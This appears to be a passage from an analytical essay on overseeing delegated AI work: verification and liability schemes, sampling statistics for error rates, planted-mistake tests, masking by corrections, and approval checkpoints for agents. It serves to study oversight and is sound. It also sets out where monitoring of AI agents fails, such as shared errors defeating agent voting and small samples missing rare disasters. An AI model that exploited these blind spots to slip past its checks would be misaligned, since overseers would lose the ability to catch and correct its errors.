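Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a framework for delegation between people and AI agents that covers most of the same topics, but their rule for bounding a task is stricter. A delegator should hand over a task only if someone can verify the outcome precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the delegator should keep splitting it until the parts match the available checks, such as formal proofs or automated tests. This works well for a computer program made of separate functions but less well for a contract, because testing each clause separately would not reveal an omission.

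They suggest checking the work with an outside auditor, a cryptographic proof that a program ran correctly, or a vote among several agents. A cryptographic proof has the same gap as a Lean proof, since the program that ran may be the wrong one. Voting is weaker still when models share mistakes. Their scheme rewards agents whose answers match the majority, so an agent that alone noticed a common error would lose the reward by reporting it.

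Their rule for when to stop depends on whether an action can be undone. If a reversible part of the task fails, the system may give it to another agent. If an irreversible and important part fails, the system must stop or call a person. This is a sensible way to decide which mistakes to check for before the work goes out and which to check for afterwards.

Tomašev and colleagues also try to make someone bear the loss. An agent would deposit money before starting and forfeit it if the work is bad. When work passes through a long chain of agents, there would be certain points, which they call *liability firebreaks*, where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask the person for new authority. An AI agent has no money of its own, so the company behind it would have to supply a deposit large enough to cover a serious mistake.

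One part of the scheme would put the user back in the vigilance trap. The system assumes that the work is good unless the user challenges it within a set period, and to do so the user must match the agent's deposit. A client who can't tell that a contract is faulty won't challenge it in time. If the fault comes to light later, the agent's reputation suffers but the client may recover nothing. The agent's deposit therefore protects only people who can already check the work, unless an independent auditor can also challenge it.

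The framework is a design, and Tomašev and colleagues report no measurements of how well it works. It relies on agents' records of past success, which leave out mistakes that nobody found. They also admit that an agent could inflate its record by taking only easy tasks.

### When the human check adds nothing

If a machine and its automatic checks leave very few mistakes, a human reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose 1,000 outputs reach the reviewer and five are wrong. She catches one of the five, a catch rate of 20%. She also changes 1% of the 995 right ones for the worse, which is about ten. The firm started with five faulty outputs and has paid her to turn them into 14. If *f* is the share of right outputs that the checker spoils, the check reduces mistakes only when

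*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

Here *e* is the error rate of the work that reaches the reviewer. In this example, she would have to introduce errors into fewer than about one in 1,000 correct outputs to do any good. A reviewer who can send doubtful work back but not change it is less likely to introduce errors, but each false alarm still wastes time.

A reviewer who adds nothing may make her colleagues less careful and her clients too trusting, and the firm can blame her for mistakes. Removing her frees her time and forces whoever runs the system to decide openly whether the remaining errors are acceptable.

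Tomašev and colleagues accept part of this argument. They suggest that short, low-stakes tasks with little uncertainty could bypass their elaborate protections, because the protections might cost more than the task is worth. They also want minimum checks for work such as financial transactions and health data, because competing suppliers would otherwise skip checks to save money.

A firm can justify dropping the human check only if it has measured what the check contributes on the firm's own work. A low catch rate isn't sufficient reason to drop it, since catching one mistake in five may be worthwhile if the mistake could kill someone. The measurement may also miss the reviewer's most useful contribution. She might be poor at finding wrong dates but notice that a debtor has died, a problem nobody thought to include in the test. A check that adds nothing now may become necessary after the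 software changes or the firm takes on a new kind of client.

By then the firm may no longer employ anyone who can do it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving people some tasks that an AI agent could have done, to keep up their skills, and acknowledge that this is somewhat less efficient. The comparison should include this lost efficiency, because a firm that stops both doing and checking the work can no longer tell when the machine gets worse.

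## Checking some of the work instead of all of it

Few tasks meet the conditions for handing over the checking, so a person will still have to check much delegated work, though not necessarily by reading all of it. A reviewer with 100 hours for 1,000 contracts can spend six minutes on each, or an hour on 100 of them. An hour gives her time to compare a contract with the client's emails, which she can't do in six minutes. But the other 900 contracts then go out unread, so she needs a good way to choose the 100 and some idea of what she is missing in the rest.

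### Choosing by harm, reversibility and uncertainty

A check is worth more when a mistake is likelier, more harmful or harder to undo. In the preprint *Counting the Bandages*, independent researcher Lijo (2026) turns this into a rule by treating checking as a search. Suppose a draft contains at most one serious mistake. If there is one, a checker finds it after five minutes on average and repairs it in ten, while a missed mistake takes up ten hours of someone's time. Each mistake she catches saves 590 minutes. If a share *e* of drafts contain a mistake, her chance of finding one in the first minute is about *e*/5, so that minute saves 590 × *e*/5, or 118 × *e*, minutes on average. This is more than the minute she spends only if *e* is above about 0.85%.

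The break-even rate depends heavily on the cost of a missed mistake:

| Cost of a missed mistake | Error rate above which checking saves time |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10% |
| 10 hours | 0.85% |
| 100 hours | 0.08% |

A firm whose AI system makes errors in 1% of documents might reasonably check its contracts but not its internal memos. How easily an error can be reversed also matters. A wrong figure in a letter takes a minute to correct before the letter is sent, but may take hours afterward.

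In this model, a more accurate machine mainly saves the checker time. To minimise the total time lost, she should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if the machine's error rate is 10%, and about four if it is 2%. In both cases, about 0.85% of drafts still go out with a mistake, because she stops when another minute of checking would save less than a minute of time lost to mistakes. Fewer mistakes get through only when the machine's own error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point she stops checking altogether.

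The checker also has to know the error rate. If the true rate is 10% and she believes it is 1%, she loses 33.5 minutes per draft, counting the extra mistakes she misses. If she instead believes the rate is ten times higher than it is, she loses only seven minutes. When in doubt, she should assume a higher rate. Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer that checked briefs containing nine figures. When he told it that the drafter erred ten times less often than it did, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When he told it the true rate, it let none through. People may respond differently.

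Some harms can't be measured in minutes, and the person who decides how much to check may not be the one harmed by a missed mistake. A law firm that counts only its own hours will check less than its clients would want.

Nobody knows the chance of a mistake in each contract, so the checker needs signs of which contracts are likely to contain one. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026), a framework for checking research results produced by AI, has a person review the results on which automated tools disagree or reach no conclusion, and claims that can be read in more than one way. Suppose signs like these flag 100 of 1,000 contracts, and those 100 contain 60 of the 100 mistakes. A reviewer who catches 70% of the mistakes in the contracts they read would find 42 by reading the flagged contracts, but only about seven by reading 100 chosen at random.

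The other 40 mistakes are in contracts that raised no warning, perhaps because all the tools share the same misunderstanding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) suggests choosing some of the work to check by risk and some at random. If the reviewer reads 50 of the unflagged contracts, she should expect about two to contain a mistake. If she finds many more, she can conclude that the warnings work badly.

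### Before the work, during it, after it, or in a dispute

Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that when people stop watching each step of an AI agent's work, the checking moves to other points. For example, a person can check the work of an agent that pursues unpaid invoices at four points.

| When | What a person can check | What the check can do |
|---|---|---|
| Before the work | Who owes the money, and what the agent may do without asking | Stop the agent from pursuing the wrong person |
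| During the work | The exact claim, just before the agent files it | Keep a faulty claim out of court |
| After the work | The filed claim, against the invoice and bank records | Limit the harm, if the firm can still correct the claim |
| In a dispute | The debtor's evidence that the claim is wrong | Put things right for someone who never used the agent |

In *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, the person in charge sets the conditions for an acceptable result before the work begins, which makes the standard harder to lower later. If a result falls short, that person must have the work redone, accept it with a label recording the problem, openly change the target, or reject it. For a debt claim, the conditions might be that the sum matches the invoice to the penny and that the debtor's name matches the company register. A reviewer with these conditions is less likely to approve a claim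 merely because the agent's approach looked sensible.

Constant approval requests during the work tire people out. Shi and DiFranzo would save them for steps that have serious consequences, are hard to undo, involve a lot of uncertainty or affect people other than the user. They also want each request to describe what will happen. If an agent is about to buy a flight, the user needs to see the itinerary, final price, travellers and restrictions before the agent pays, because "shall I proceed?" gives the user nothing to check.

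A plan to undo a mistaken action has to cover its effects too. Restoring an old version of a file doesn't recall the copies that customers have downloaded. If an action can't be undone, it needs a stronger check beforehand.

Checking work when someone disputes it matters most to people who had no earlier chance to object. If an AI agent wrongly pursues someone for a debt, that person needs a reference number, a person to contact and records that still exist when they complain. Complaints also reveal mistakes that the firm's checkers missed, but only if somebody noticed them.

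It can be hard to find out which of these checks a product allows. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 public documents about AI agents, of which 46 were research papers. They looked for clear descriptions of several features:

| Feature | Documents that describe it clearly (of 63) |
|---|---|
| The tools the agent can use | 40 |
| Records of what the agent did | 37 |
| When someone can stop it before a consequential action | 6 |
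| A checker that is independent of the agent | 4 |
| How to undo or repair an action | 2 |
| How an affected person can challenge an action | 1 |

Many more documents mentioned these safeguards vaguely. The counts don't show how common the safeguards are, because one person did the main coding, the researchers chose documents that were rich in detail, and a product may have controls that its public documents leave out. But a buyer who relies on public documents will learn far more about what an agent can do than about how to stop it.

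### What a clean sample can support

Suppose a reviewer picks 300 of a machine's outputs at random, checks them and finds no serious mistake. If the machine made such mistakes in 1% of its outputs, the chance of 300 good ones in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. She can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 1%. To support any other low rate *e* at the same confidence, she needs a number of outputs without a mistake of about

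3 / *e*

| Outputs checked, all without a mistake | Error rate is below (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If she finds one mistake, she needs to check about 475 outputs instead of 300 to support a mistake rate below 1%. Lijo uses the same calculation to work out when a person may stop checking. With his break-even rate of 0.85%, the person may stop after checking 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no mistakes.

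Random sampling is useful for estimating an AI's error rate, but it's a poor way to remove mistakes. A random sample of 300 outputs with no mistakes is about as informative about a batch of 300,000 as about a batch of 10,000. If the larger batch has an error rate just under 1%, it contains almost 3,000 mistakes, and checking a sample leaves nearly all of them in place. Even a reviewer who reads a random 10% of outputs and catches 70% of the mistakes in them removes only 7% of all the mistakes.

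Many samples are too small to show that errors are rare. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes AI agents that find studies of people working with AI and combine their results. A second AI system checked the numbers the agents had taken from 30 papers and found no errors in the means, standard deviations or sample sizes. Even if that system overlooked nothing, the agents could still have made such errors in up to 9.5% of papers. The researchers also reviewed samples of 30 papers themselves at each stage, and reasonably call this a sanity check.

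A small sample is much better at detecting a high failure rate than a low one. Bodkin and colleagues calculate that if 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 5% would fail, it takes 45 audits to have a 90% chance and 90 to have a 99% chance.

### When a clean sample misleads

A reviewer can learn almost nothing about rare disasters from a sample of 300 contracts. If one contract in 10,000 contains a clause that could bankrupt the client, all 300 would be clean 97% of the time. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, she would need about 30,000 clean contracts, which is 30 years' output for a firm that produces 1,000 a year. The firm would do better to look for that clause in every contract, or to limit what the agent may agree to without approval.

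Uncommon kinds of work cause a similar problem. If 2% of a firm's contracts involve foreign suppliers, a random sample of 300 will include about six of them. If all six are clean, the firm can conclude only that the error rate for such contracts is below 39%. It can take a separate, larger sample of them, as long as someone has realised they might be different.

The results also apply only to the system that the reviewer sampled. A new model, new instructions or a new type of client can change the error rate. A firm that checks 25 contracts a week needs 12 weeks to reach 300, so if its supplier updates the model every two months, it will never check 300 contracts from a single version. Carrying over older results may be reasonable after a small update, but the firm would be guessing that the update had little effect on the error rate.

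Finally, the reviewer may miss mistakes in the sample. If she catches only half of them, finding none in 300 contracts supports an error rate below 2%, not 1%. The programmers who fixed 39% of the silent defects in an agent's code would have had to find no mistakes in about 770 outputs, instead of 300, to support a rate below 1%. If a reviewer never catches a certain kind of mistake, no sample is large enough to show that it is rare.

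In *RSI-Prime* (2026), two people independently reviewed 400 randomly chosen records of decisions that the project had identified in source messages. They accepted the quality judgments in 97.5% of the records. The paper acknowledges that this audit could not show how many decisions the project had missed, because the sample included only decisions it had already found. Checking a sample of a contract's clauses likewise doesn't show whether a clause is missing.

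### Planting mistakes to test the checker

To allow for missed mistakes, the reviewer has to know her catch rate, *c*. She can measure it if somebody plants mistakes in the work and counts how many she finds. Airports do this with baggage screeners, because real bombs are so rare that airports can learn almost nothing from a screener's record of finding them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, describe software that inserts stored X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives into the images of some passengers' bags. Many countries require it, and airports use it to improve detection and to identify screeners who miss too many threats.

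A law firm could plant 50 mistakes among 1,000 contracts. If the reviewer finds 35 of them, her estimated catch rate is 70%, though with only 50 planted mistakes the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 81%. At a 70% catch rate, if she also found 21 real mistakes, there were probably about 30 in total, so about nine remain.

This works only if the planted mistakes are as hard to find as the real ones. If she had caught only 50% of the real mistakes, there would have been 42 of them, and 21 would remain. Riz à Porta and colleagues studied this problem because the airport images sometimes have visible flaws or show implausible situations, which could make them less useful. Mistakes that a firm's AI system has made before are a good source of realistic plants, but they don't include any that nobody has caught.

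Planting mistakes can also change the reviewer's catch rate. If ten of the 1,000 contracts contained a real mistake, the 50 planted ones would raise the share of faulty contracts from 1% to about 6%. People find a larger share of targets when targets are more common, so the reviewer may catch more of the real mistakes. That helps while the planting continues, but the measured catch rate will be too high for the months after it stops. Planting five mistakes a month would affect her catch rate less, but it would take ten months to produce an estimate as precise as the one above.

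The firm also has to pay someone to write the planted mistakes, and the reviewer spends time on them that she could have spent on real ones. The firm must then remove every planted mistake before a contract goes out, because one that reaches a client does as much harm as a real one. When an AI agent does live work, such as making payments, it is safer to run the test on a copy of the system.

Regulators require the airport software, but that doesn't prove it improves detection. In the search experiments, which are better evidence, bursts of common targets with feedback helped people find rare ones. Those bursts also caused more false alarms, so a firm that plants mistakes should count how many good contracts its reviewers reject.

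### When corrections hide a weak performer

A firm can also overestimate the machine if it looks only at work that a person has already corrected. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, calls this *masking*. In the paper's example, a machine gets 66.7% of its outputs right, and a checker repairs 70% of the mistakes. Out of 1,000 outputs, the machine gets 667 right and the checker repairs 233 of the other 333. The firm sees 900 good outputs and may conclude that the machine is right 90% of the time, which is 1.35 times its real success rate.

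If the firm then dismisses the checker because the results are so good, the number of faulty outputs rises from 100 to 333. The checker's repairs can also mask a decline in the machine's performance. Suppose a software update lowers the machine's success rate from 66.7% to 50%. If the checker's catch rate stays at 70%, the share of good outputs after checking falls only from 90% to 85%. The checker is now repairing 350 outputs instead of 233, but a manager who looks only at finished work won't see that.

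The remedy is to keep a sample of outputs before anyone corrects them and score that sample separately. Many firms could do this cheaply by saving the AI system's first drafts, though someone still has to work out which drafts were wrong.

The figure of 1.35 depends on an unusual assumption. In Azevedo's model, the 66.7% is an estimate from past records that lose relevance as they age, and he cautiously treats the discounted evidence as if it showed no success. The machine in his example actually succeeds 80% of the time, so with the same checker it would deliver 94% good outputs, or 1.18 times its true success rate. Masking happens whenever someone corrects the work, but the effect here is smaller than 1.35 suggests.

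Azevedo also calculates how much of the work a checker has to review. If *s* is the machine's success rate, *c* the catch rate and *p* the share of outputs that must be good, and the checker picks outputs without knowing which are faulty, then

minimum share to review = (*p* − *s*) / [(1 − *s*) × *c*]

He works this out for a weaker machine with a success rate of 55%, a catch rate of 65% and a target of 80%. Of 1,000 outputs, 550 are already good, so the checker has to repair 250 more. She would repair about 292 if she reviewed everything, so she has to review 250/292, or about 85%, of the outputs, which saves her very little work.

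With the better machine and checker from the masking example, she needs to review only 57% of the outputs to meet the same target. If warnings point her to the outputs most likely to be wrong, she can review even fewer. But if reading so much work lowers her catch rate from 65% to 55%, she can't meet the target with the weaker machine even if she reviews everything. Azevedo concludes that the firm shouldn't delegate a task in its current form when it can't meet the target. The firm needs a better performer, a better checker or smaller tasks.

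The paper is a preprint by a single independent researcher. He tested the theory mainly in simulations that share its assumptions, including a fixed catch rate, and says they are not a study of real production. The arithmetic above doesn't depend on the simulations, but a firm would have to measure its own values of *s* and *c* before using it.

### Experts who know where to look

Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, presents checking as the skill that makes delegation productive, rather than as work to minimize. He calls it calibrated vigilance, which means examining a claim more closely the more likely it is to be wrong. This is a judgment about what to trust, unlike the vigilance Mackworth studied, which meant watching for rare signals over long periods.

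His example is a physicist who worked with an AI system and finished a calculation in two weeks that would have taken him months alone. The physicist checked the reasoning wherever his expertise suggested it might be wrong, and accepted the rest. If he had checked every step, he would have repeated the whole calculation and saved no time, but without any checking he would have published the machine's errors.

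If this account is right, the fourth premise of the vigilance trap is false for the physicist, since he caught enough mistakes and kept most of the saved time. The account also fits the driving experiment, in which people found more hazards when they knew which side of the road to watch. In Lijo's model, an expert who takes two minutes to find a mistake leaves one in 0.34% of drafts, compared with 0.85% for an expert who takes five. But a single success is weak evidence, the comparison with months of work is an estimate, and Kubsch doesn't say how many mistakes the physicist may have missed.

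The argument doesn't extend to people who lack the expertise. Kubsch considers a student who asks why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. An AI system might reply that gravity does negative work on the ball as it rises, so some of its energy is lost. This is wrong, because the ball regains that energy on the way down and loses energy mostly when it deforms against the floor. But the terminology is correct, and a student who doesn't know how gravity and energy are related can't find the error by being careful. A misconception is worse, because it can lead the student to accept a wrong answer and doubt a right one.

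Someone who asks an AI system about a diet or solar panels is in a similar position but has less protection than the physicist. The physicist could have done the calculation himself if he had distrusted the machine, and he sent the result to a journal whose reviewers might catch mistakes he had missed. A member of the public usually can't do either. It is sensible to treat the answer as uncertain and take it to someone who can check it, but this uses up some of the time and money the AI system was supposed to save.

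Expertise isn't enough either. The Delaware lawyer knew how to look up a quotation. Kubsch argues that a fluent, confident answer can keep people from using what they know, and that an expert who accepts it may do more harm than a careful novice, because others trust the expert. His paper is theoretical, and he acknowledges that no study has yet measured this kind of vigilance and tested whether it predicts who catches a confidently stated mistake.

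### Doing some of the work by hand

The physicist's expertise came from years of doing calculations himself. Kubsch treats judging work and producing it as separate abilities, each of which people build by practicing it. If so, a lawyer who only reviews contracts practices judging them but not drafting them. One safeguard is to keep drafting some by hand.

Suppose a contract takes a lawyer ten hours by hand, or seven with an AI system, including a careful check. Delegating ten contracts saves her 30 hours. If she drafts one of the ten herself, she saves 27. In general, someone who does 10% of the work by hand gives up about 10% of the time saved, which seems worth it to keep a skill that the firm may need when the AI system fails.

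Doing some of the work without AI may not be enough to keep the skill. The Polish endoscopists still worked without AI on some days, so if AI caused their decline, occasional practice didn't prevent it. Nobody knows how much manual work a lawyer or programmer would need, and the amount probably differs between skills.

*How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?* describes a 2014 simulator study that compared two ways of returning control to the driver. The car handed over either at fixed intervals or when the driver had looked away from the road for too long. People controlled the car better when the handover was predictable. This favours setting a regular day for manual work over waiting until someone seems inattentive, but the study measured how well people controlled the car just after a handover, not whether they kept a skill over years.

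The same survey cites an experiment in which people who steered throughout, with automation only as a backup, held their lane better than people who switched between automatic and manual control. In office work, this would mean that the lawyer drafts and the AI system looks for mistakes. She keeps her skill without special practice sessions, but gives up most of the time that delegation saves. This arrangement is probably a good choice for unusual or very valuable contracts.

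What people practise matters too. The airline pilots kept their hand-flying skills but had trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next. A lawyer who fills in standard clauses by hand once a week may likewise preserve the wrong skill. She needs to draft some contracts where she has to work out what the deal requires, including a few with unfamiliar problems.

She could use the manual work as a check by drafting one contract in every 20 before she sees the AI system's version, then comparing the two. If her draft has a clause on the supplier's bankruptcy and the AI system's does not, she will see the omission. The firm also learns how long the work takes by hand and what mistakes its own lawyers make. Drafting these contracts by hand gives up about 5% of the time saved. She and the AI system may miss the same things, so agreement between the drafts doesn't prove that either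 is complete.

Firms can also test directly whether people still understand the work. Bodkin and colleagues propose such a test for AI companies. The people responsible for a piece of AI research would explain it to independent auditors, without using AI to analyse the work or produce their answers. They would get short notice, so that they couldn't learn the material just for the audit. If they failed, the company would have to pause the release of anything that depended on the work. However, people who can explain a design may still overlook a mistake in it.
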